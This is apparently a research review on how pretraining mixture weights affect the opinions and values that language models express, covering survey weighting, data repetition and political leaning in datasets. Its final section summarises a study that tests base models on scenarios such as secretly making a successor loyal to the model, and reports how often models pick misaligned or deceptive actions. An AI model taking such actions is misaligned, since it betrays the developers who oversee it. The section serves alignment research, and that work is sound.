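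The smaller model also gave the correct answer 36% of the time when random errors outnumbered it four to one, compared with the 20% that averaging implies. So a consistent minority can count for more than its share if the majority errs unpredictably. When the majority followed a consistent false rule, models preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons when the rule had 60% of the data, and in 90% when it had 80%. If opinions behave like arithmetic, which is far from certain, a group whose texts express a coherent outlook would have somewhat more influence than its weight suggests.

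Language models also respond to clues about a source, but less fully than the formula implies. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's website address in front of its text for the first 90% of training. They could then steer the model toward a type of source by starting a prompt with an address. A 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 60.9 on a set of common-sense questions when given the address of a trivia site, but 53.6 when given that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's address made the model's freely generated text several times less toxic than text from an ordinary model given no address.

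In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) found a weaker response when the clue was a country. They note that a model asked when the school year starts will say September, even though it has probably also read the right answers for Australia and India. They trained models on English-language news from four continents and asked 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country. Although the prompts named the country and continent, a 3-billion-parameter model choosing between two candidate answers ranked the right one higher for both countries being compared in only 21% of cases. A model that had also seen such labels during training did so in 24%.

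The first model had not been trained on labels in that format, which probably hurt its performance. Larger models may also do much better, since the figure for 1-billion-parameter models was only 6 to 8%. But if a model still gives the most common answer despite a clear clue, the training mixture influences more of its answers than the ideal formula implies.

### Separating how many from what they think

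Two things determine the pooled answer: how often each group appears in the text, and what each group says. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, separate them for voting. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a voter's background, then

$$P(V, B) = P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

The mixture weights help to set $P(B)$, the frequency of each background in the training text, which differs from its frequency among voters. Argyle and colleagues correct for this difference after training with a method they call silicon sampling. They turn the backgrounds of real respondents in a representative survey into short first-person descriptions and have the model answer once for each one. The average of the answers then reflects the survey's mix of backgrounds instead of the training text's.

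In the two-source example, suppose A and B represent equally large groups, so the true share of "yes" is 0.50, but the training weights are 90/10. If each description is 1,000 times more likely in its own group's text than in the other's, the two answers average 0.50. If each is only 20 times more likely, the answers are 0.80 and 0.39, which average 0.59. Vague descriptions therefore let the training weights influence the average.

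A single prompt usually cannot replace this procedure. Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on flips of coins with every possible bias, then looked for a prompt that would make the networks predict as if the coin were equally likely to be one that lands heads 20% of the time or one that lands heads 80% of the time. No prompt achieved this optimally, because evidence tends to narrow the possibilities to one coin, but further training of the parameters could. A user can therefore get one group's answer from a prompt more easily than a particular balance between two groups.

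Argyle and colleagues asked GPT-3 to list four words describing Democrats or Republicans from the perspective of survey respondents. Human judges thought that people had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists, compared with 61.7% of the real ones. This shows that the lists were plausible, which is a weaker result than matching the respondents' opinions. Argyle and colleagues warn that even if a model can draw on a group's part of the distribution, that part may not represent the real group faithfully.

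That warning points to a second effect of the weights, which is that they influence how well the model learns each $p_i$. The algebra assumes that the model has learned each one perfectly, but a real model has little to learn from when a group's weight is tiny, so it fills the gaps with what it learned from other groups. Silicon sampling can correct how much each group counts, but it cannot supply opinions that the model never learned.

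### A comparison with seats in a parliament

If weights allocate influence, the usual ways of setting them resemble ways of allocating seats in a legislature. The analogy is limited, since nobody elects a domain and its texts do not debate or bargain, but it makes the choices easier to see. The table uses the three languages from earlier, which make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the text.

| Rule | What counts equally | Influence of a token in the smallest language relative to one in the largest | Political counterpart |
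|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Each token | 1 | Seats in proportion to population |
| Temperature, τ = 2 | Neither tokens nor languages | 9.5 | European Parliament |
| Uniform | Each language | 90 | UN General Assembly |
| Minimax | No fixed unit | Depends on the losses | Aid for the worst-off region |

Temperature sampling corresponds to what the European Union calls degressive proportionality, under which larger countries have more seats in the European Parliament but fewer per inhabitant. Germany has about 150 times as many people as Malta and 16 times as many seats (96 to 6). A temperature of about 1.8 would produce the same ratio.

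At τ = 2, each language's weight is proportional to the square root of its text volume. This resembles a rule that the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 for international assemblies. Penrose reasoned that in a country of $n$ people who vote at random, the chance that one vote decides the result is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so people everywhere would have the same influence if each country's delegate had voting power proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. He assumed that each delegate casts a single vote for the national majority, so that the minority's votes are lost. His reasoning therefore does not apply to a linear pool, in which a minority view within a language keeps its share of that language's weight.

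Uniform weighting gives each language the same weight, as the UN General Assembly gives each state one vote, and UniMax does this until a language runs out of text. Minimax weighting, as in DoReMi, allocates weight by need, so it has no good parliamentary counterpart.

None of these rules is based on the number of people. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a common standard of fairness, proportionality, under which a group with $x$% of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least $x$% of the decisions. Proportional sampling does not meet this standard, because it is proportional to the amount of text. Someone who has published a million words has a thousand times the influence of someone who has published a thousand words, and someone who writes nothing has none.

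### Whether text counts as opinion

Most writers in a training collection wrote for purposes other than shaping a model, often before language models existed, so their text is not a vote in the sense of a deliberate choice by someone who knows what is being decided. Bachmann and colleagues observe that people who supply data typically get no recognition or payment and have no meaningful say in how a system works. They propose asking stakeholders which types of data they want and in what proportions, then combining the answers into a mixture. Stakeholders would then vote on the weights directly, instead of having the text itself treated as votes.

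The objection is right about legitimacy, because combining people's writing does not show that anyone authorised the result. But the weights are still an aggregation rule in a descriptive sense, since a procedure can aggregate inputs that nobody offered as votes. An average of house prices, for example, combines the decisions of thousands of buyers, none of whom meant to contribute to a statistic.

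A second problem is that texts describe many views that their writers reject. Historians quote fascists, novelists invent murderers, and an encyclopedia article on abortion sets out several positions. The pool therefore combines what sources are likely to contain, not what their writers believe. An ideal model partly avoids this problem because it continues a prompt the way similar passages continue. A question asking for a personal opinion resembles passages in which people give their own opinions more than it resembles a history book.

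A source's influence on a model's answer depends on both its weight in the mixture and how likely the prompt is to appear in that source. Suppose an encyclopedia has a weight of 20% and a discussion forum 2%, but a request for an opinion is 50 times more likely to appear in the forum. The forum then has five times the encyclopedia's influence on the answer. A small weight on forums can therefore affect a model's expressed opinions more than a large weight on Wikipedia. The training data also represents only the opinions that people write down, and the people who argue in forums are not typical.

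The last objection is that predicting a view is not the same as holding it. A model can continue a sermon and an atheist's blog equally well, and it would be strange to say that it believes both. This is reasonable as a claim about belief, but representativeness concerns expressed values, and a base model expresses values only through its continuations. The objection is stronger for an assistant, because post-training teaches the model to answer as one particular character, somewhat like a strong prompt that is always present. If that character's answers resemble only a narrow part of the training text, the mixture weights of the rest may hardly affect them.

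## Computing weights that would represent a population

Somebody has to decide what "representative" means before a developer can calculate representative weights. At least four definitions are possible, and they lead to different weights.

### Four senses of representativeness

Coverage, the least demanding kind of representation, requires only that a model learn enough from a group's text to express the group's views when a user asks for them. Population matching sets each group's weight to its share of the population, so a group with 8% of the people supplies 8% of the training tokens. Equal standing gives every group the same weight regardless of size, as uniform sampling does with languages. Opinion matching sets a target for the model's answers rather than for the weights. If 53% of a population agrees with a statement, the model should agree 53% of the time.

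In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call this last property distributional pluralism. A model has this property if it is as likely as a named population to give any particular response to a prompt. They distinguish it from Overton pluralism, where a model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers, and steerable pluralism, where a model faithfully adopts a perspective on request. Coverage may be enough for those two, because a model can describe or adopt a view that it would rarely express by default.

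Suppose a population has a larger group with 92% of the people and a smaller group with 8%, and the smaller group wrote 0.1% of the collected text. In a survey, 50% of the larger group and 90% of the smaller group agree with some statement, so 53% of the population agrees. The people who write about the subject are more sceptical, and 40% of the larger group's relevant passages and 80% of the smaller group's support the statement. The table shows how often an ideal model, which averages its sources, would agree if the question is equally likely to appear in either group's text.

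| Aim | Weight of the smaller group | Model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| None (proportional sampling) | 0.1% | 40% |
| Coverage | Enough to learn from, say 2% | 41% |
| Population matching | 8% | 43% |
| Opinion matching | 33% | 53% |
| Equal standing | 50% | 60% |

The population-matched mixture misses the survey result by ten points because it corrects for how much each group wrote, but not for which members of the group did the writing. Opinion matching reproduces the survey result by giving the smaller group a weight four times its share of the population, which offsets the sceptical writers in the larger group.

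The 33% weight is correct only for this question. Suppose that on a second question, the writers are typical of their groups, and 30% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree. The correct weight for the smaller group is then 8%. But a mixture has one set of weights for both questions. The weight with the lowest squared error is about 20%, which puts the estimate of the population's agreement off by five points on each question.

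Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties with distributional pluralism. A distributionally pluralistic model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. It also needs a target population, and a general-purpose assistant has no obvious one. For many open-ended questions, nobody knows how often people would give each answer. Those frequencies are easier to find for multiple-choice questions. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) takes its target from the joint World Values Survey and European Values Survey, which cover adults in 92 countries with samples nationally representative for gender, age, education and religion.

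### Survey weighting

Pollsters have a similar problem whenever some groups answer more readily than others. Their standard correction, post-stratification, multiplies each person's answer by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If $s_i$ is group $i$'s share of the population, the same correction for text is

$$u_i = \frac{s_i}{N_i / N}$$

This is the upsampling factor for a mixture whose weights equal the population shares. In the example, it is 0.92 for the larger group and 80 for the smaller one. Sorensen and colleagues make a similar proposal, which is to pretrain on more text from the target population. They reason that a model trained by prediction learns how that population talks.

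The method assumes that every group is in the sample. Weighting cannot represent a group that wrote nothing, and if a group wrote very little, the result depends on a few people. In 2016 a poll by the University of Southern California and the *Los Angeles Times* gave one 19-year-old man in Illinois up to 30 times the weight of the average respondent, and his answers alone could shift the national margin by about a point. Pollsters often cap such weights, which makes the result more stable but adds some bias.

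Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics that define the groups correlate with the answers. Before the 2016 US presidential election, many state polls did not weight by education, although graduates were more likely both to respond and to support Hillary Clinton.

Even with the right groups, weighting works only if the people sampled from each group are typical of it. Many pollsters had started weighting by education by 2020, yet the polls were further off than in 2016. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research could not establish why, but thought it plausible that Republicans who answered polls differed from Republicans who did not. Text probably violates this assumption more than polls do, because pollsters at least try to reach a random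 selection of people, whereas writers select themselves.

Writers can differ a lot in their opinions from people who share their personal characteristics, because those characteristics predict opinions rather poorly. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), personas built from survey respondents' details explained only 19% of the variation in the respondents' answers. Weighting by those details cannot correct for differences that fall in the other 81%.

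Finally, a developer has to know which group wrote each text. Lucy and colleagues could identify a website owner's country or occupation only if the site had a page describing the owner. Most pages don't include the writer's age, religion or income, so a developer would have to guess from the language, the web address or the subject, and any errors would carry over into the weights.

### PAIR, a small tested case

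Eckman and colleagues tested survey weighting on a much smaller problem, the labels that people give to tweets. Their method, PAIR, calculates post-stratification weights for the annotators, scales and rounds the weights to whole numbers, and copies labels from under-represented groups until each label appears as many times as its weight.

The PAIR simulation started with 3,000 tweets that people had labelled as offensive or not, and assumed a population in which half the people take offence easily and half do not. A representative dataset had six labels per tweet from each type. Deleting three of the six labels from the easily offended type left that type with a third of the labels instead of half. The weights are 0.5 divided by 1/3, or 1.5, for the easily offended and 0.5 divided by 2/3, or 0.75, for the others. The first weight is twice the second, so PAIR copies each of the three remaining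 labels from the easily offended type once.

The researchers trained a small language model on each dataset to predict how likely people are to find a tweet offensive. With the unbalanced labels, its predictions were further from the true share of people who took offence, and the error grew as the two types differed more. With PAIR, the error was about the same as with the representative data. A standard accuracy score for yes-or-no predictions barely differed between the datasets, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the imbalance.

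PAIR did not improve predictions of hate speech, which few annotators reported in any group. But it seemed to help with hate speech too on the tweets that divided annotators most evenly.

This is encouraging, but the simulation satisfies the assumptions of survey weighting by design. There are only two types of people, people of the same type behave alike, and the researchers know each person's type. The correction also requires only a doubling, compared with the 80-fold increase in the earlier example.

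### Survey answers as the objective

The alternative is to ignore who wrote the text and search for weights that produce the right answers. A developer could keep the proxy-model procedure that methods such as Olmix use and replace the benchmark score with a distance from survey results:

$$M(w) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} d\left(P_{\theta(w)}(\cdot \mid q),\; P_G(\cdot \mid q)\right)$$

Here $Q$ is a set of survey questions, $P_{\theta(w)}(\cdot \mid q)$ is the distribution of answers from a model trained with mixture weights $w$, $P_G(\cdot \mid q)$ is the population's distribution, and $d$ is a distance between the two distributions. The rest of the procedure would stay the same, except that the solver could also be constrained to keep predicted benchmark scores within, say, 1% of the best achievable.

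This procedure does not require knowing anyone's group or assuming that writers are typical. In the example, it would find the 33% weight by trial. The domains could be topics, websites or groups of people.

The closest tested method seems to be the one in *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences* (2026), which chooses weights to make one model resemble another. It gives more weight to domains that the target model predicts better than the model in training does. With a 124-million-parameter model and Google's Gemma-2B as the target, the chosen weights consistently brought the two models' distributions closer than the Pile's default weights did. Direct imitation of the target, where possible, worked better still. So mixture weights can move a model towards a chosen distribution, but not precisely. Matching a population would be harder, because a model assigns a probability to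 any text, but a population's answers are available for only some questions.

A base model continues text instead of following instructions, so getting reliable answers from it takes some care. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) has base models continue an interview between a researcher and a participant, then uses a second model to sort the free-text replies into the survey's categories. The sorting agreed reasonably well with an expert's (kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Proxy models with 30 million parameters, the size that Olmix uses, would probably produce mostly nonsense in an interview like this. A developer could instead compare the probabilities that the proxies give to each answer option, but might still need larger and more expensive proxies.

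The choice of distance measure also matters. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared models with World Values Survey respondents from five countries. How close the models appeared to the respondents depended on the prompting method and on how answers were drawn from the model. Two common measures, mean squared distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence, correlated only weakly. Two developers with the same data and target population could therefore end up with quite different weights.

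### Fitting the questionnaire

A model can also match the survey without matching the population on anything else. The risk is smaller with mixture weights than with training on survey answers, because a mixture of 64 domains has only 63 numbers to adjust, too few to memorise a long questionnaire. But the search could still favour domains that improve the answers for irrelevant reasons, such as because they report the survey's own results or contain many multiple-choice questions.

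Training a model directly on survey answers can make it better at predicting the typical answer but worse at reproducing disagreement. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained models on 15 World Values Survey questions from 12 countries and tested them on six others. Each model predicted a respondent's answer from a short description of that person. Training raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter model from 49.7% to 57.9% and reduced the average distance between the predicted and actual distributions from 0.69 to 0.55 steps on the answer scale. But the standard deviation of its answers fell from 64% to 50% of the human standard deviation, and for Nigeria it was only 11%.

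Ziaei then rewarded a smaller model for matching the distribution. The distance fell from 1.01 to 0.84, but the spread of answers also fell, from 73% to 21% of the human level. The average distance can therefore improve while the model loses most of the variety in a population's answers. A base model with no survey training had a distance of 0.52, about as low as the best trained model's, although its answers were more spread out than people's.

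Matching each question separately can also get the relationships between answers wrong. A model might express support for two policies at the right rates without reflecting that people who favour one tend to oppose the other. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) compared a model trained on the Reddit posts of particular groups with one prompted to answer as a member of each group. Training came closer to the human answers on individual questions, and prompting did slightly better on the correlations between questions, but neither reproduced the correlations in the human data.

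The usual safeguard is to hold some questions out of the search. Holding out random questions is a weak test if the rest cover the same topics. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) uses a stricter design, in which models train on questions about four of the ten values in a European survey and are tested on questions about the other six, partly in countries left out of training. Testing on new questions is probably more important than testing on new countries. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports that models trained on survey data do slightly worse on unseen questions than on unseen countries.

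Survey training sometimes generalises. Ziaei cites a study in which a model trained on 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments came 26% closer to human answers in new studies. It is less clear whether better survey answers change a model's behaviour on other tasks. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate version of a model on survey answers from each of ten cultures, then tested how well each version recognised text that people in different cultures find offensive. Llama 3.1 scored 0.76 on a scale where 1 means that each version does best on its own culture. Adding descriptions of everyday situations and local norms raised this to 0.89, but two other models improved by only 0.02. A developer could therefore use survey answers to compare mixtures, train on ordinary text, and check the chosen mixture on tasks other than surveys.

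### How much text there is

Both routes can require more text than a group has written. If the collection in the example contains 15 trillion tokens, the smaller group's 0.1% is 15 billion tokens. In a training run of 10 trillion tokens, a weight of 8% is 800 billion tokens, or about 53 epochs of the group's text. A cap of four epochs, like the caps in UniMax, would limit the group to 60 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the run.

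More generally, if a developer allows at most $e_{\max}$ epochs, the longest run that can give every group its population share is

$$R_{\max} = \min_i \frac{e_{\max}\, N_i}{s_i}$$

For the smaller group this is 4 × 15 billion / 0.08, or 750 billion tokens, about an eighth of Olmo 3's main run. The limit matters less in a short final stage. In a midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens, a weight of 8% needs only 8 billion tokens, so the group's text would not have to be repeated.

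Some groups have far less text. *NE-BERT* (2026) describes a model for nine languages of Northeast India whose developers had only 1,002 sentences in Pnar and 2,463 in Kokborok. They counted these sentences 100 times when building the tokenizer so that it would include enough of each language's words, but did not upsample them during training because the model would have overfitted.

### How many repeats are useful

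The four-epoch rule comes from experiments by Muennighoff and others in 2023. According to Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, that work found almost no loss from repeating a dataset up to four times, meaningful gains up to about 16 times, and none after about 40. The amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as $e_i$ passes over $N_i$ tokens is roughly

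$$N_i\left[1 + c\left(1 - \exp\left(-\frac{e_i - 1}{c}\right)\right)\right]$$

where $c$ sets how quickly repeats lose value. The 2023 experiments put it at 15.4, so no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times the original text. The table applies the formula to the group with 15 billion tokens.

| Epochs | Weight in a 10-trillion-token run | Equivalent fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (proportional) | 0.1% | 10 billion tokens |
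| 4 | 0.6% | 56 billion |
| 16 | 2.4% | 159 billion |
| 40 | 6% | 228 billion |
| 53 | 8% | 238 billion |

Raising the weight from 2.4% to 8% removes 560 billion tokens of other text and adds the equivalent of 79 billion fresh tokens. Even that gain may be an overestimate. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) points out that the formula levels off but never declines, whereas models trained on too many repetitions of a small domain start to get worse at it.

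The 2023 experiments, however, repeated the whole training set. Sedova and colleagues repeated only a scarce part of a mixture and kept the rest fresh. In more than 2,000 training runs, the best number of passes reached 15 to 20, which they attribute to the fresh text slowing overfitting. In a case close to the example, they trained a 539-million-parameter model on English and 50 million tokens of German, so that one pass over the German was about 0.1% of a full run. The best weight for German was 1.9%, or around 20 passes. For the group with 15 billion tokens, 15 to 20 passes would allow a weight of 2.3 to 3%, several times the four-epoch limit but well short of 8%.

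Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found much lower limits in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*. The best number of passes was about five for mathematics and fewer for Wikipedia, code and medical text. Their scarce text took up more of the run, at 2.5 to 10% per pass, so each repeat displaced a lot of web text. That may explain some of the gap, although the best number of passes hardly changed within that range. Domains that the model predicted well could be repeated more often, with a correlation of −0.94 between the best number of passes and the loss. A model is likely to predict a small group's writing poorly if it is unlike the rest of the collection, so that writing can probably be repeated fewer times.

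The two studies also report different effects of model size because they differ in the length of training. Sedova and colleagues report that larger models overfit sooner, as a larger model memorises faster from the same number of tokens. Li and colleagues found that larger models tolerate slightly more repeats, but they increased the amount of training text along with model size, as developers normally do.

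Developers already repeat some training data. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models that made four passes over 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text. Later training may allow more repetition, since *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports up to 64 passes over the target data before overfitting during fine-tuning. All these limits concern how well a model predicts text. The best number of passes for representing a group's opinions could be different, and a model trained 50 times on the posts of a few thousand people may reproduce their opinions instead of those of the group they belong to.

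Repetition also affects the search for weights. At a weight of 8%, a proxy run one hundredth as long as the full run would go through the group's text less than once, so the search would not detect the harm from the full run's 53 passes. Zhou and colleagues showed with Wikipedia articles that a developer can avoid this by cutting the scarce text in the same proportion, here to 150 million tokens.

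Groups with scarce text compete for the same training budget. Sedova and colleagues compared equal weights with weights proportional to each domain's size for two scarce domains trained together. Equal weights gave a lower average loss when both domains had plenty of text, but proportional weights did better when text was limited. Giving groups equal weight therefore raises average loss most where they have written little.

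### Substitutes for missing text

The easiest substitute to obtain is text that the developer has already discarded. Sedova and colleagues compared training on the top 1% of web pages by quality score, which had to repeat many times, with training on a larger set from the top 10%. After 30 billion tokens, the loss on high-quality text was 2.80 with the narrow set and 2.33 with the broader one. The same trade-off should apply to a group whose pages often fail quality filters. A developer could relax the filter for that group before repeating the pages that passed, and the additional text would at least come from members of the group.

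Translation can produce as much text as a developer wants, but a Yoruba translation of an American newspaper contains the subjects and opinions that American journalists chose. It may still help a model learn Yoruba, and Sedova and colleagues cite evidence that good text in another language can partly replace scarce text in the target language for language modelling. But translations could make the model represent a group's opinions less accurately, because they would take up part of the weight that the group's own writing should have had.

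Synthetic text made by rephrasing a group's existing pages keeps most of their content, although it may tone down the writers' style or stronger opinions. A model that writes new text in a group's voice can draw only on its own idea of that group, which tends to be too uniform. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, the persona explained about 70% of the variation in answers from Gemini and GPT-5-mini, compared with 19% of the variation in people's answers. Re-weighting the answers to match the population made almost no difference. In Ziaei's tests, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 produced only about 60% of the human spread. Some methods narrow the range on purpose. *CAReDiO* (2025), which generates training data about national cultures, instructs a model to keep the more widely accepted features of a country's culture and avoid the others. The resulting data may be a good introduction to the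 country, but it leaves out people who disagree.

Commissioned text avoids most of these problems. A developer could choose the writers or speakers at random, as a survey does, and would know which groups they belong to. The main difficulty is volume. To reach 8% of the 10-trillion-token run with four passes, the group in the example would need another 185 billion tokens. People speak about 9,000 words an hour, or roughly 12,000 tokens in English, so this would take about 15 million hours of recordings. A midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens is more realistic. Even for a group with no existing text, reaching 8% of that stage with four passes would take only 2 billion tokens, or about 170,000 hours of speech.

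Much less may be enough if the conversations are about the right things. Ziaei describes a study in which researchers interviewed people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted their survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The researchers used the transcripts as prompts, so we don't yet know whether a model would learn as much from training on them. Which of a group's opinions the model learned about would also depend on the interviewer's questions.

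## Whether weighting content changes a model's values

Representative weights are useful only if they affect a model's values. This requires that the model's opinions reflect those in its training text, that changing the text changes the model's opinions, and that the change lasts through post-training. Some evidence supports each of these claims, but almost none of it comes from experiments that reweighted human-written text.

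### Political leanings in training text and in models

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of Olmo 3 and two older models, Falcon2 and Pythia, chosen because their data overlap as little as possible. They left out code and mathematics, then had two language models classify each remaining English document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

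| Training data | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Demonstrations | Olmo 3 post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 | 0.96 |
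| Preference pairs | Olmo 3 post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The true ratios may be higher, because in a test on news articles the classifier recognised only 59% of left-leaning articles, compared with 75% of right-leaning ones.

The last column compares the data with the models on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. For the data, Ceron and colleagues counted how many documents support or oppose a position on each issue. For the models, they used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, and collected 2,160 answers to each statement across many wordings. The average correlation is 0.88. Only Pythia's correlation is not statistically significant, and Ceron and colleagues attribute this to its many invalid answers.

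A correlation over eight issues is weak evidence of cause, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge. With so few points, the plausible range for Falcon2's correlation runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The four pretraining datasets are also so similar, with stances that correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, that a model would match almost any of them. If a model correlates at 0.92 with its own dataset, and that dataset correlates at 0.96 with another, the model must correlate at 0.77 or more with the other one, even if it never trained on it. The results therefore cannot show that Olmo 3 got its opinions from Dolma 3 in particular. They are also little guide to how strong a model's stances are, since a model whose stances were all half as strong as those in its data would still have a perfect correlation.

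Another possibility is that both the data and the models reflect public opinion. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, tested this with 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. A survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans about each case. For example, 53.6% of respondents (77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats) agreed with the Court that states could not ban in-person religious gatherings during the pandemic. Xu and colleagues put the same questions to eight models. They also searched five pretraining datasets for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how far each document supported the Court's decision.

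The models' answers correlated strongly with the documents but not with the survey. This suggests that the usual mixtures do not produce a model that represents the American public, at least on these questions. However, only two of the eight models had trained on exactly the dataset that Xu and colleagues searched. Llama 3 70B also both rated the documents and was one of the models tested, so if its biases affected its ratings, the models and the data would look more alike than they are. Some searches also returned few documents, such as the 206 found for a case about lethal injection in Dolma, an earlier version of Olmo's data.

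### Similar politics in different mixtures

The four pretraining datasets that Ceron and colleagues studied come from different sources and went through different filters, yet they lean the same way on all eight issues. Among documents that lean either way, the left-leaning share ranges only from 62% to 72%. Developers' usual decisions about sources and filters therefore seem to have little effect on the political leaning of the resulting dataset. For example, Olmo 3's mixture changed a lot between pretraining and midtraining, but its ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents fell only from 1.77 to 1.66.

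The stances vary more in strength than in direction. On free-market economic policy, for instance, the stance in the Pile and RefinedWeb differs about twofold in strength from that in the two Olmo 3 datasets.

None of these developers was trying to change the political balance. Individual websites can differ in leaning even when averages over millions of them are similar, so a developer who sorted documents by leaning could change the balance quite easily. If Olmo 3's developers wanted equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents (an arbitrary but simple target), they could upsample the right-leaning documents by a factor of 1.77. This would raise their share from 2.17% to 3.84% and displace less than 2% of the other text. Olmo 3 used its web pages for only 0.55 epochs on average, so even the upsampled pages would appear about once each. Limits on repetition are an obstacle to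 upsampling a language with little text, but they would not be one here.

The harder question is whether the model would change. Ceron and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Training the same model on different text

Unlike correlations, experiments can show cause and effect. In 2023, Shangbin Feng and others continued the pretraining of older, much smaller language models on partisan news and social media posts. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally moved towards the politics of the new text, but often not far. Ceron and colleagues summarise this and similar work as showing that developers can slightly change a model's political leaning.

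Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, ran a similar test on newer models. They collected 52,304 articles found in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the Wikipedia versions and another on the Grokipedia versions. Since both sets cover the same subjects, the comparison isolates the effect of how each encyclopedia treats them.

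They then had each model debate simulated users with left-wing or right-wing outlooks and measured how often it accepted a user's argument. Both kinds of user argued for both sides of each proposition. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase as a burden on workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it as state overreach. Before any fine-tuning, the four models tested accepted left-wing users' arguments 13.6 percentage points more often than right-wing users' arguments, even when both argued for the same position.

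| Model | Left–right gap after Wikipedia | Left–right gap after Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.1 points | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.6 points | +0.1 points |

This is good evidence that the slant of a text can change a model's behaviour when the subject matter stays the same. But the experiment replaced all of one encyclopedia with the other, which is like moving a domain's weight from zero to 100%, so it does not show what a 60/40 mixture would do. It also measured how the models respond to other people's arguments, and their own stated opinions may have moved more or less. Finally, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B seem to have been post-trained as assistants before the experiment, in which case no post-training followed that could have undone the change.

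### Adding text about AI systems

The most thorough experiment on pretraining itself, *Alignment Pretraining* by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), tested whether a model behaves worse if its training text describes AI systems behaving badly. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining.

The models differed only in the text about AI in their training data. The researchers trained one on ordinary text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent machines. This removed about 9% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating other text. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AI systems that take a harmful or deceptive action, and the other's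 described AI systems that face the same temptation and resist it. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

To test the models, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions with the help of Claude Opus 4.5. Each question states that the model is an AI assistant, describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers left the other 1,503 out of the documents to see whether any effect would generalise. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

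| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Situations held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that filtered text rarely shows an AI system in a high-stakes situation, whereas the added documents often show one considering the harmful option and explaining why it is wrong. Adding bad examples had a small effect, and none on the held-out questions.

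The result for held-back questions is important because the researchers had written thousands of documents for each of the other questions, which comes close to training on the test. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar dangers, so a trained model could do well on all of them by learning that AI assistants pick the responsible-sounding option.

After post-training, the model with added documents about aligned AI averaged 45% on seven capability benchmarks, compared with 49% for the model trained on ordinary text. Most of the gap came from two benchmarks covering science questions and everyday physical reasoning, where it scored 11 points lower on each. On MMLU it scored only 2 points lower. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

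Adding the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in a final stage of a billion tokens that was half synthetic, changed the base models at least as much as including them from the start. The late stages used 500 million synthetic tokens, about a tenth as many as training with the documents throughout. A domain's average weight is therefore a poor guide to its effect on values, too.

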